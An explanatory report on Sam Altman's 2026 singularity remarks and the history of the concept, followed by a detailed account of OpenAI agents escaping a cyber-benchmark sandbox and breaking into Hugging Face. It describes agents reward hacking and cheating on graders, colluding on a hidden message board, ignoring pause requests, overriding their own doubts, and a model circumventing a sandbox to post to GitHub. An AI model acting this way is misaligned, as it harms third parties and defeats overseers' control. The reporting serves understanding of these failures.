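# Sam Altman's singularity remark and the OpenAI sandbox escape of July 2026

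## What do "singularity" and "sandbox" mean?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that AI models it was testing had left their closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 25 July the podcast Relentless released an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said we are now "in the singularity". The press reported the two together, and commentators have since argued over whether to take them as hype, a warning or a plain security failure.

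Some of that disagreement is about facts, and much of it is about what words mean. "Sandbox" is a computer security term with a fairly settled meaning. "Singularity" has had several meanings since the 1950s, and people who use it seldom say which one they mean.

### The vocabulary of an AI test

OpenAI trains large AI models and sells access to them. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* describes Hugging Face as a platform where developers build, share and deploy models. Researchers also share collections of data there. Some of that data is used to test AI models, so Hugging Face could hold the answers to a test.

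The intruders were a large number of AI agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out many steps of a task by itself. While a chatbot asked about a holiday might write an itinerary, an agent can compare fares, fill in the booking form and try another date if the flight is full. Attackers had used AI before to write phishing emails or automate single tasks, but this intrusion ran on an agent system from start to finish, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The attack log held more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were.

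The models were OpenAI's, and they were undergoing an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for such a test, which lets people compare different models' results. This benchmark, ExploitGym, measures skill at cyberattacks. It has 898 problems built from real software flaws, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains.

A test like that is run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside. An environment can be called a sandbox however well or badly it does this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which carry out whatever a model wants to do (editing a slide presentation, for instance) and limit what code it can run. Such environments are not unusual. Jon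 Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, gave two British examples in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*: a system that lets people work on confidential health service data behind double firewalls, and one in which the financial regulator runs automated trading programs. The degree of isolation can also vary. OpenAI cut off internet access for some tasks and left it on for others.

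Safeguards work on the model's behaviour instead of its surroundings. They include refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and monitors that raise an alarm. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to study the attack with commercial models, the safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from the attacker.

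This bluntness is partly why a laboratory switches off some safeguards when it wants to know how dangerous a model could be. A model that refuses every question about cyberattacks scores zero, however skilled it is. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the filters that normally stop high-risk cyber activity because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability. The results then help the company decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Engineers testing a car's top speed similarly remove the speed limiter and use a closed track. But the laboratory has to run the model at its least restrained before it knows how dangerous that is, and it relies mainly on the sandbox for protection.

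A model's behaviour is misaligned when it goes against what its developers or users intended. It is like a cat-sitter who runs out of food and feeds the cat by breaking into a neighbour's kitchen, which nobody wanted. Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI gives the example of a program from about a decade ago that played a boat-racing game. It learned to circle round, repeatedly collecting the same targets, and never finished the race.

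Most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. Both terms fit the July incident, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) summarized as models breaking into a company while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Neither term implies that a model is malicious or wants to get free.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a proper value. For example, 1 divided by a positive number grows without limit as that number shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first person on record to apply it to history, in a conversation that his colleague Stan Ulam later paraphrased. Von Neumann said that technical progress kept accelerating and seemed to approach a singularity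 beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He doesn't appear to have been talking about intelligent machines.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, and he thought it more likely than not to arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

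The argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. Even if each machine designs a better one, the improvements may shrink or take longer to find, and the sequence would then level off. Thorstad, a philosopher, makes this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Chip makers kept doubling hardware capacity at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only by adding people and money, because their research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

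Thorstad also considers how fast growth must be to count as an "explosion". Intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to multiply a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. Both are exponential growth, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the current level. If the rate rises more steeply than that, for example with the square of the level, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a definite date. In one such model, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A machine could therefore improve itself for decades without anything most people would call an explosion.

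Good made his "last invention" claim on the condition that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage sometimes omit this condition.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did quote the condition, but did not believe anyone could meet it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches. Superhuman intelligence did not have to come from AI alone. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.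 He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge drew two conclusions that Good had mostly not discussed. First, past the singularity "our models must be discarded", because people can foresee what a greater intelligence will do only about as well as animals can foresee what people will do. He said science-fiction writers had noticed this first, when they extrapolated carefully and reached a point they could not see past. Second, he expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

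Vinge also discussed sandboxing, which he called confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules and using only their results. Vinge answered with a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with a thin line of communication to captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they would surely hit on "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that competition would then favour machines without them. A program can escape a badly built sandbox with far less than the speed advantage Vinge imagined.

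The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he called it neither utopian nor dystopian. In his account, machines improve their own designs in a cycle that unaided people cannot follow, but people merge with the machines and so "gain power over our fates". This is close to the opposite of what Vinge expected. Kurzweil added that the same powers would also amplify people's destructive inclinations.

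His two dates refer to different events. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. By some accounts a computer has already passed, though the neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the Turing test is "a test of human gullibility". Kurzweil is waiting for a computer to pass a harder version, with rules he agreed to in a bet with Mitch Kapor.

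The singularity proper he put at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) sets out the sum behind that date:

- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars buys 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world spends about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, so one year's new hardware comes to 10⁹ × 10¹⁷, or 10²⁶, which equals the whole of humanity.
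- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars buys 10²⁶, and a year's new hardware is a billion times humanity.

Kurzweil did not count the first crossing as the singularity because he thought the change was not yet profound enough. AI Impacts objected that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion, when matching all of humanity already sounds disruptive. That objection seems right. The date depends on a guess about how much is enough, and on the assumption that the software will be ready by the time the hardware is.

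In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept both dates and stressed that the word is a metaphor for how hard the change is to comprehend from here, and that nothing becomes infinite. He also recalled writing in 2005 that we were "in the early stages of this transition". Claiming to be in the singularity is a much stronger claim if it is an event, as it mostly was for Vinge, than if it is a period with a long run-up, which almost anyone can claim to be in.

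Kurzweil thought the transition had begun because the curve of progress was reaching its "knee", where it visibly turns upward. But as Seth told Live Science, an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it, so the fact that we seem to be at the knee is no evidence that we are. Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

### Four criteria

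Together, these writers make four claims: machines surpass people, machines improve themselves, events become unpredictable, and people lose control. Good and Vinge argued that some of these claims are linked, but their arguments could be wrong. Someone who says "singularity" can mean any one of the claims without the others.

Machines could surpass people and stay under control, as Good's condition requires. Superhuman intelligence could also come from Vinge's human-computer links, without any machine rewriting itself. Self-improvement without superhuman intelligence is more familiar. Programmers have long used software to make better software, and Crowcroft cited compilers, the programs that turn written code into something a computer can run, as an old example. Fortune (2025) explained that people in AI use "takeoff" to mean the moment AI begins to improve itself. When Altman wrote about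 it that June, he made clear that he did not yet mean a fully automated process. In von Neumann's version, ordinary human progress makes events unpredictable. Loss of control doesn't require great intelligence either, since a computer virus that spreads beyond its author's reach is usually a short, unsophisticated program.

News outlets also defined the singularity differently when they explained Altman's remark. Fortune (2026) described it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, a report for ABC News, described technology that can improve itself, with progress that may be hard to control fully. Live Science described a point past which people can neither predict nor control where the technology goes. Readers would therefore look for different evidence before agreeing with Altman, such as a machine smarter than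 people under Fortune's definition or one building its successor under ABC's.

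## What did Altman say on the podcast?

Altman made the remark, which news outlets later reported, on the interview podcast Relentless. The host, Ti Morse (2026), titled the 70-minute episode *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup*.

Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment." In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, a report for Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that Altman recalled chatting with colleagues over lunch about ten years earlier about superintelligent AI, which they didn't expect to see themselves. Zahn quotes him as saying they did this "in a very not-serious way". Altman said he had been waiting for this his whole life and thought it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". For the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what comes next.

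Altman must have meant "This is the moment" loosely, as something like "these are the times" rather than the announcement of an event, since he also said that no single moment is the tipping point.

Zahn's report attributes to Altman the claim that AI can now improve itself, but none of the Altman quotations in it mention self-improvement. The claim comes from Zahn's explanation of the word "singularity".

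### "Alternative visions"

Altman also said that some of the "alternative visions painted by other companies" were "quite terrifying", and that he would make sure they met resistance and did not come about.

Altman named no company, but the press took him to mean Anthropic, the rival that makes the Claude models. Zahn noted this and read the comment as a criticism of rivals' warnings. He also wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model in April because people could use it to get past cybersecurity protections, and quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed in June that governments should be able to block the release of unsafe AI. The Romanian news site HotNews tagged its story, *Șeful OpenAI spune că am ajuns în „singularitatea”* (Jucan, 2026), with the names of Anthropic and Amodei.

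Anthropic is a reasonable guess. But the "vision" could also be a future that another company wants to build and Altman dislikes, rather than a warning. When Altman discussed the singularity on another podcast in December, the conversation included a complaint that the AI industry had in effect been offering people wealth in return for their freedom and their say over the future, which made them sound like happy pets. If Altman already had that in mind in July, he was objecting mainly to what his competitors promise rather than to their warnings.

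### The essay behind the remark

The best guide to what Altman means by "singularity" is *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), an essay he posted on his blog on 10 June 2025. He begins by saying that we are "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. It lies some distance from the singularity, and a traveller crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the time.

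That suits the essay, in which Altman argues that an enormous change can feel ordinary to the people living through it. He wrote that robots were not yet walking the streets and people still died of disease, although AI systems were already "smarter than people in many ways". He thought people get used to advances and "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they want to know when it will write a beautiful novel.

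Altman described several feedback loops driving the change. In one, people use AI to do AI research faster, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. He said scientists were already telling him that AI had made them two or three times as productive, and that progress would look very different if they could do ten years of research in one year, or in a month. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from an AI system rewriting its own code with nobody involved.

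Another loop is economic. AI creates value, which attracts investment in data centres, and those data centres run more powerful AI that creates more value.

The loop through robots was still hypothetical. Altman asked readers to suppose that people make the first million humanoid robots in the old-fashioned way, and that those robots can then operate the whole supply chain by mining and refining minerals, driving trucks and running factories. They could build more robots, which could build chip factories and data centres. He didn't say how fast the robots would multiply, though the timeline depends heavily on it. A million robots would become a billion in about ten years if their number doubled every year, but in about fifty if it doubled every five years.

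These loops can strengthen one another, since robot-built chip factories would give researchers more computing power and better AI would make the robots more capable. They can also hold one another back, because a new training method is of little use to a laboratory that has to wait three years for chips. So the whole system could well speed up gradually, even if one part, such as software research, could move very fast on its own.

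Altman also expected the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of its electricity as data centre construction becomes automated. He put an average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, one kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill, covers about 2,900 queries.

In the essay, Altman wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that can work out new insights would probably follow in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. By 2035, he thought, people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonize space the next. Yet in the 2030s they would still love their families and "swim in lakes". Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he expected people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution.

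This gentle outcome depends on people staying in control, a condition similar to the one Good attached to his "last invention". Altman suggested first solving the alignment problem, by which he meant being able to guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure was social media feeds, which are very good at keeping people scrolling but work against what those people would want on reflection. He also warned that a small misalignment can do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system. After alignment, he wanted to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without any one person, company or country holding too much of it.

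The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts, then critiqued them in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He objected that Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that all will be well "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". The two disagree about what happens if nobody solves alignment in time. Altman lists solving it as one of the steps ahead, while Mowshowitz thinks the outcome will be bad unless people manage it.

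### Can a singularity be gradual?

Mowshowitz objects to the word "gentle", while Matteo Wong objects to "singularity". In his Atlantic essay *The Singularity Is Not What It Seems*, Wong argues that a gradual process in which people, AI, capital, chips and robots reinforce one another does not fit the classical definition.

Wong is right by Good's and Vinge's standards. Good described machines that design their successors without people, but in Altman's research loop people still do the research with AI's help. Vinge expected a runaway, whereas Altman wrote that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

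Altman's idea of the singularity is closer to Kurzweil's than Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests by contrasting Altman's gradual transformation with "an unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version. Kurzweil's singularity is also a period, and Altman's line that "the merge happens slowly" would fit in one of Kurzweil's books. The two men differ more over how much has to happen first. Kurzweil set a very high threshold of computing power and expected the world to reach it in 2045, while Altman was willing to use the word "singularity" in July 2026.

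Without some threshold, it is hard to say what would count against Altman's claim. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, people could take each new AI capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Altman's essay also describes exponential progress as "one smooth curve" that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Seth doubts claims to have reached the knee of the curve for the same reason. If Altman is right about the curve, someone in 1995 could have announced the singularity with as much justification.

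Altman could fairly reply that the curve passes real landmarks, such as the point where AI does a large part of AI research. But then the landmark is the interesting claim, and it would be clearer to state it and give the evidence. In the essay's loose sense of "singularity", the remark is probably true, because the research and investment loops exist. That is a much smaller claim than most people would understand from the word.

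### Other executives

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had spoken more cautiously of the "foothills of the singularity", an image that leaves most of the climb still ahead. It would fit much of Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, where the climb has started and still feels easy.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has dismissed such talk. Nvidia's chips do much of the world's AI computing, so he profits from excitement about AI at least as much as Altman does. His dismissal is therefore slight evidence against the charge that Altman's remark was promotion. Elon Musk, who now runs a competitor to OpenAI, agreed with Altman and posted "We are in the Singularity" on X.

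These men were all talking about much the same technology, so they probably disagree about what "singularity" means at least as much as about the technology itself.

### "On the eve of the singularity"

Altman did say that we are "on the eve of the singularity", as headlines reported in December 2026. He said it in an interview with Ben Horowitz and Erik Torenberg, which Horowitz's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), released on its podcast on 6 December. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying he thought the "SF crowd is right that we are on the eve of the singularity". He was agreeing with a view that he attributed to the AI world in San Francisco.

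Taken literally, Altman's statement that the singularity had not quite begun is a retreat from his remark five months earlier, in July, that we were in it. But elsewhere on the podcast he asked how we are supposed to "live through the singularity" now that AI can make discoveries at "this incredible rate", as if it were already under way. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, also has him say that the strangest thing about living through the singularity so far is how odd time has come to feel.

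That last line is weak evidence about his choice of words. Another translation on the same site, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), has "this great change" instead of "the singularity". The translations also differ on whether the hosts were asking about a policy proposal by Dario Amodei or by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Still, the English quotations show that Altman switches between "in" and "on the eve of" without much care. "On the eve of" doesn't really fit a gradual singularity, since it has no first day.

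Altman's view of the risks had changed more than his wording. In July he called the singularity "hugely positive". In December he said he was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong for them. Sanders (2026), in the Newsweek report *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, also quotes him as saying, "Things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control." Altman wanted to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, so that people can still understand what is happening and make good predictions. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he regretted having to reach this conclusion.

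Reports differ on who would set the limit. Sanders writes that Altman wanted governments to do it, while Stanciuc writes that he wanted AI laboratories to agree on it among themselves. In 凤凰网's second translation, he says society may need such a limit and that OpenAI is already discussing the details with other laboratories. He did not think the limit had to last forever, because he expected people to get smarter too. Machines could explain things to them better, or advances in biology and brain interfaces could raise their abilities, which is close to Kurzweil's merger of people and machines.

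Altman's view of prediction had also moved closer to Vinge's. He said that people in 2000 could forecast 2020 fairly accurately, and people in 2020 could roughly forecast 2025, but that he could not now confidently predict 2029. The year's progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. His forecast that AI would produce new insights in 2026 had come true, and the hosts discussed a 250,000-page proof that no person would ever write. Altman said that almost no experts in AI or mathematics had expected such progress at the start of the year. The day before the podcast came out, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

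Altman was still optimistic about much else. He expected AI to end the common cold, and thought people's lives would get much better even if GDP fell. But his call for limits put him closer to Amodei's position, even though the press thought he had attacked Amodei's warnings in July.

Altman's phrase about pushing the button suggests that full recursive self-improvement had not started in July, because people would still have to decide in December whether to start it. So when he said that we were in the singularity, he can hardly have meant that AI was already building better AI without people.

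## What happened when OpenAI's models left their test environment?

When the podcast came out on 25 July, the public knew about the incident mainly from two short company statements, published five days apart. Neither gave exact dates for the break-in or the number of agents involved, or made clear how long OpenAI had taken to notice. Most of these details came out over the next two months, and some changed the account of what happened.

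### What was public on 25 July

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had spent a weekend inside some of the computers that run its live service. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys its services use. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models, datasets and applications it hosts for the public, and its own published software was clean. This mattered because many developers download and run what they find on Hugging Face. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution.

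Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an AI system, but not which model it was. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into bypassing its safeguards or a freely downloadable model that had none. Either would normally mean a deliberate attack on the company. The disclosure did not consider that a well-known laboratory might be running a test and have failed to notice that its models had left the test environment.

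Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. The language models it uses to sort real security alerts from the daily noise helped it spot the intrusion. It then had AI agents go through the attack log, which Hugging Face says took hours instead of the usual days. After commercial models refused to help, it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

On 21 July OpenAI said that the intruders were its own models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". Both were being tested on ExploitGym, with their usual refusals of cyberattack requests reduced. OpenAI said they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and had gone to get them. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal", called the incident "unprecedented" and said its findings were preliminary.

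Press reports sometimes made stronger claims than OpenAI's statement did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI had called the incident the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. The closest wording in OpenAI's statement is a quotation from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who said it was "possibly the first of its kind".

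Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record noted that OpenAI had not said what data the models reached or how long they had access, and that the two companies gave materially different accounts of the break-in. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement now that it knew who was responsible.

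Pressure for answers was growing by the time of the remark. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, including how the AI had rationalized its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report but set no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. On 25 July itself, Delangue posted on X that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack so others in the industry could study them. He also wanted $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

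### The model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI had reported a different sandbox escape on 20 July, one day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called the earlier escape a separate incident.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. OpenAI staff were using it internally, and in one test they had it enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

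The staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions were to submit work publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those. The sandbox was supposed to stop it from posting anything outside, but the model spent an hour finding a way around that restriction. Earlier models had stopped trying at the same point.

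OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the idea, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited OpenAI's model in its final result.

This was much less serious than what happened to Hugging Face. The model faced two conflicting instructions and picked the wrong one, and the main consequence was that OpenAI's competitors learned a useful trick. It is harder to excuse the hour the model spent getting past a barrier meant to prevent this.

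OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It also added a monitor that reviews a model's whole course of action, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would approve. It then restored limited access several weeks before it published the report.

By 20 July OpenAI had learned that a persistent model may escape a sandbox and had built safeguards against this, but it had deliberately left them off in the ExploitGym test.

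### How far the break-in went

Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem in late July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for almost four and a half days.

Some accounts give shorter times. Hugging Face at first described a weekend, and The Decoder reported that the 17,600 actions took place over two and a half days. A weekend is about right for Hugging Face's part of the campaign, which began on other people's systems. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on the Monday.

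Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). This is less comforting than it sounds, because a human intruder who fails thousands of times will probably get tired or run out of money, while a large group of agents can keep trying until something works. Hugging Face thought that AI agents tried more routes than a human intruder would, replaced failed ones faster, and left far more evidence for the defenders to read.

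The agents took little considering how much access they gained. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test. They also read some operational records of searches. But OpenAI later said that they had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They seem to have taken so little because of what they were looking for. Intruders with the same access who wanted customers' private data could have done far more damage.

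In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that, besides Hugging Face, the models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. According to an early report, they had accessed the systems of Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face then clarified that the models had got into an unsecured application that a Modal customer was running there, and that Modal's own infrastructure was never compromised.

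The same update said that the unnamed "pre-release model" was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI also said that no models "planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face, which Forlini took to mean that none of the models involved was intended for the public. But that phrase did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI's account of 26 August says that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the break-in and copied some private test data into a public dataset. These agents played a smaller role and ran without the safeguards that customers get.

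### Why the agents kept going

In its account published on 26 August, OpenAI mainly blames the research prototype, which it calls Internal Model 1. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size does not explain why it behaved so much worse.

The model's training may partly explain its behavior. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a task and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. During one of the training runs that contributed to Internal Model 1, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files or the code that graded them. Some of these searches earned rewards, so the training reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later, which seems fair because the link would be hard to prove without training the model again in a different way.

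ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of the tasks may have no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and OpenAI had allowed some of them an enormous amount of reasoning. As they used more of it, some moved on to riskier strategies. This makes sense, because a stuck agent will try the sensible ideas first, and with enough time it will have only bad ones left.

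The agents also cooperated when they were supposed to be working separately. Agents with different tasks asked for help, shared discoveries and divided up work through what OpenAI describes as an improvised message board. Some called the group a "swarm" or a "collective". One noted in its reasoning that it had started with its own task and had since "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

OpenAI believes the agents developed the habit in training that allowed them to work together, then carried it over to settings where this was not allowed. Their cooperation was often clumsy. Agents got in the way of one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause. But cooperating let them do much more, because when one agent stopped, another could continue from what it had discovered. The group could therefore use far more computing power than OpenAI had given to any single attempt.

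OpenAI also changed its explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July it said they did so to get the test solutions. In August it still said that looking for solutions online was a primary driver, but added that most of the agents already had the correct answers, which they had obtained by cheating. Some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. They therefore continued the break-in, in many cases for days.

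OpenAI's own version of the grader did not make that check. The break-in therefore gained the agents no extra score at all.

OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate the agents' behaviour. These were METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that the investigation covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the first signs of trouble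 and the days after the break-in when OpenAI had still not noticed it.

In July Forlini had written that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Some evidence supported a mild interpretation like this. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's post-mortem, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a command that could have destroyed something in the company's cloud systems, it asked only for a simulation.

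The August account strongly suggests that the agents had some idea they were overstepping. One wrote in its reasoning that they were attacking a third party, and that this was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky. Whatever it means for a model to know something, this agent stated the problem and then returned to the goal. That is some sign of recklessness, though not of malice.

OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini noted in August. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions, which a laboratory can use unchanged or adapt. If OpenAI told the agents to leave outside systems alone, they disobeyed. If it did not, they failed to infer a limit that nearly anyone would have taken for granted. The behaviour was misaligned either way, but the two failures might need different remedies, and clearer instructions would help much more with the second.

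### The agents that declined

Some agents found the message board, read what the others were doing and refused to join in. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another described it as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and concluded, "We should not."

The agents also disagreed with each other. One proposed sending a polite email to a dataset's owner to ask for access, flagged this as an ethical concern and invited the others to consent or veto. Although the agents were in the middle of a break-in, the reply was not to write to a real person without explicit consent. Some agents went further and took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data.

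Other agents had doubts at first but later dropped them. One planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that its task did not cover this and that it should not do unauthorized harm. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead, although neither agent had the right to approve the plan.

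OpenAI takes the refusals as evidence that some ethical boundaries could hold even while the wider group moved further from its assigned tasks. That seems right. The refusals also suggest that asking whether a model would do something like this may be too simple, because agents built on the same model can behave differently depending on what they have read and who has written to them.

It is less clear how much protection the refusals gave. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack, but not all of them necessarily refused, since some may just have finished or had nothing to add. An attack of this kind also does not need every agent. If nine in ten had refused, there would still have been 120 willing agents with everybody's notes to work from.

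### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI's July statement said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true, but the dates that came out in August make it sound less impressive:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow.
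- **4 and 5 July:** Heavy activity by the agents knocks out an internal service. Security staff open an investigation and rebuild the service, which happens to wipe the message board. The people leading the response don't know that the board exists.
- **8 July:** With the cybersecurity tests running again, the agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face shuts the agents out. They turn to OpenAI's own internal networks.
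- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the break-in.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in has affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity, and staff begin to stop the ExploitGym tests. The agents have by now gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

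When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the break-in, the agents responsible were still running and were working their way into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI identified them eleven days after the campaign against outside systems began, and a week after Hugging Face had dealt with the break-in.

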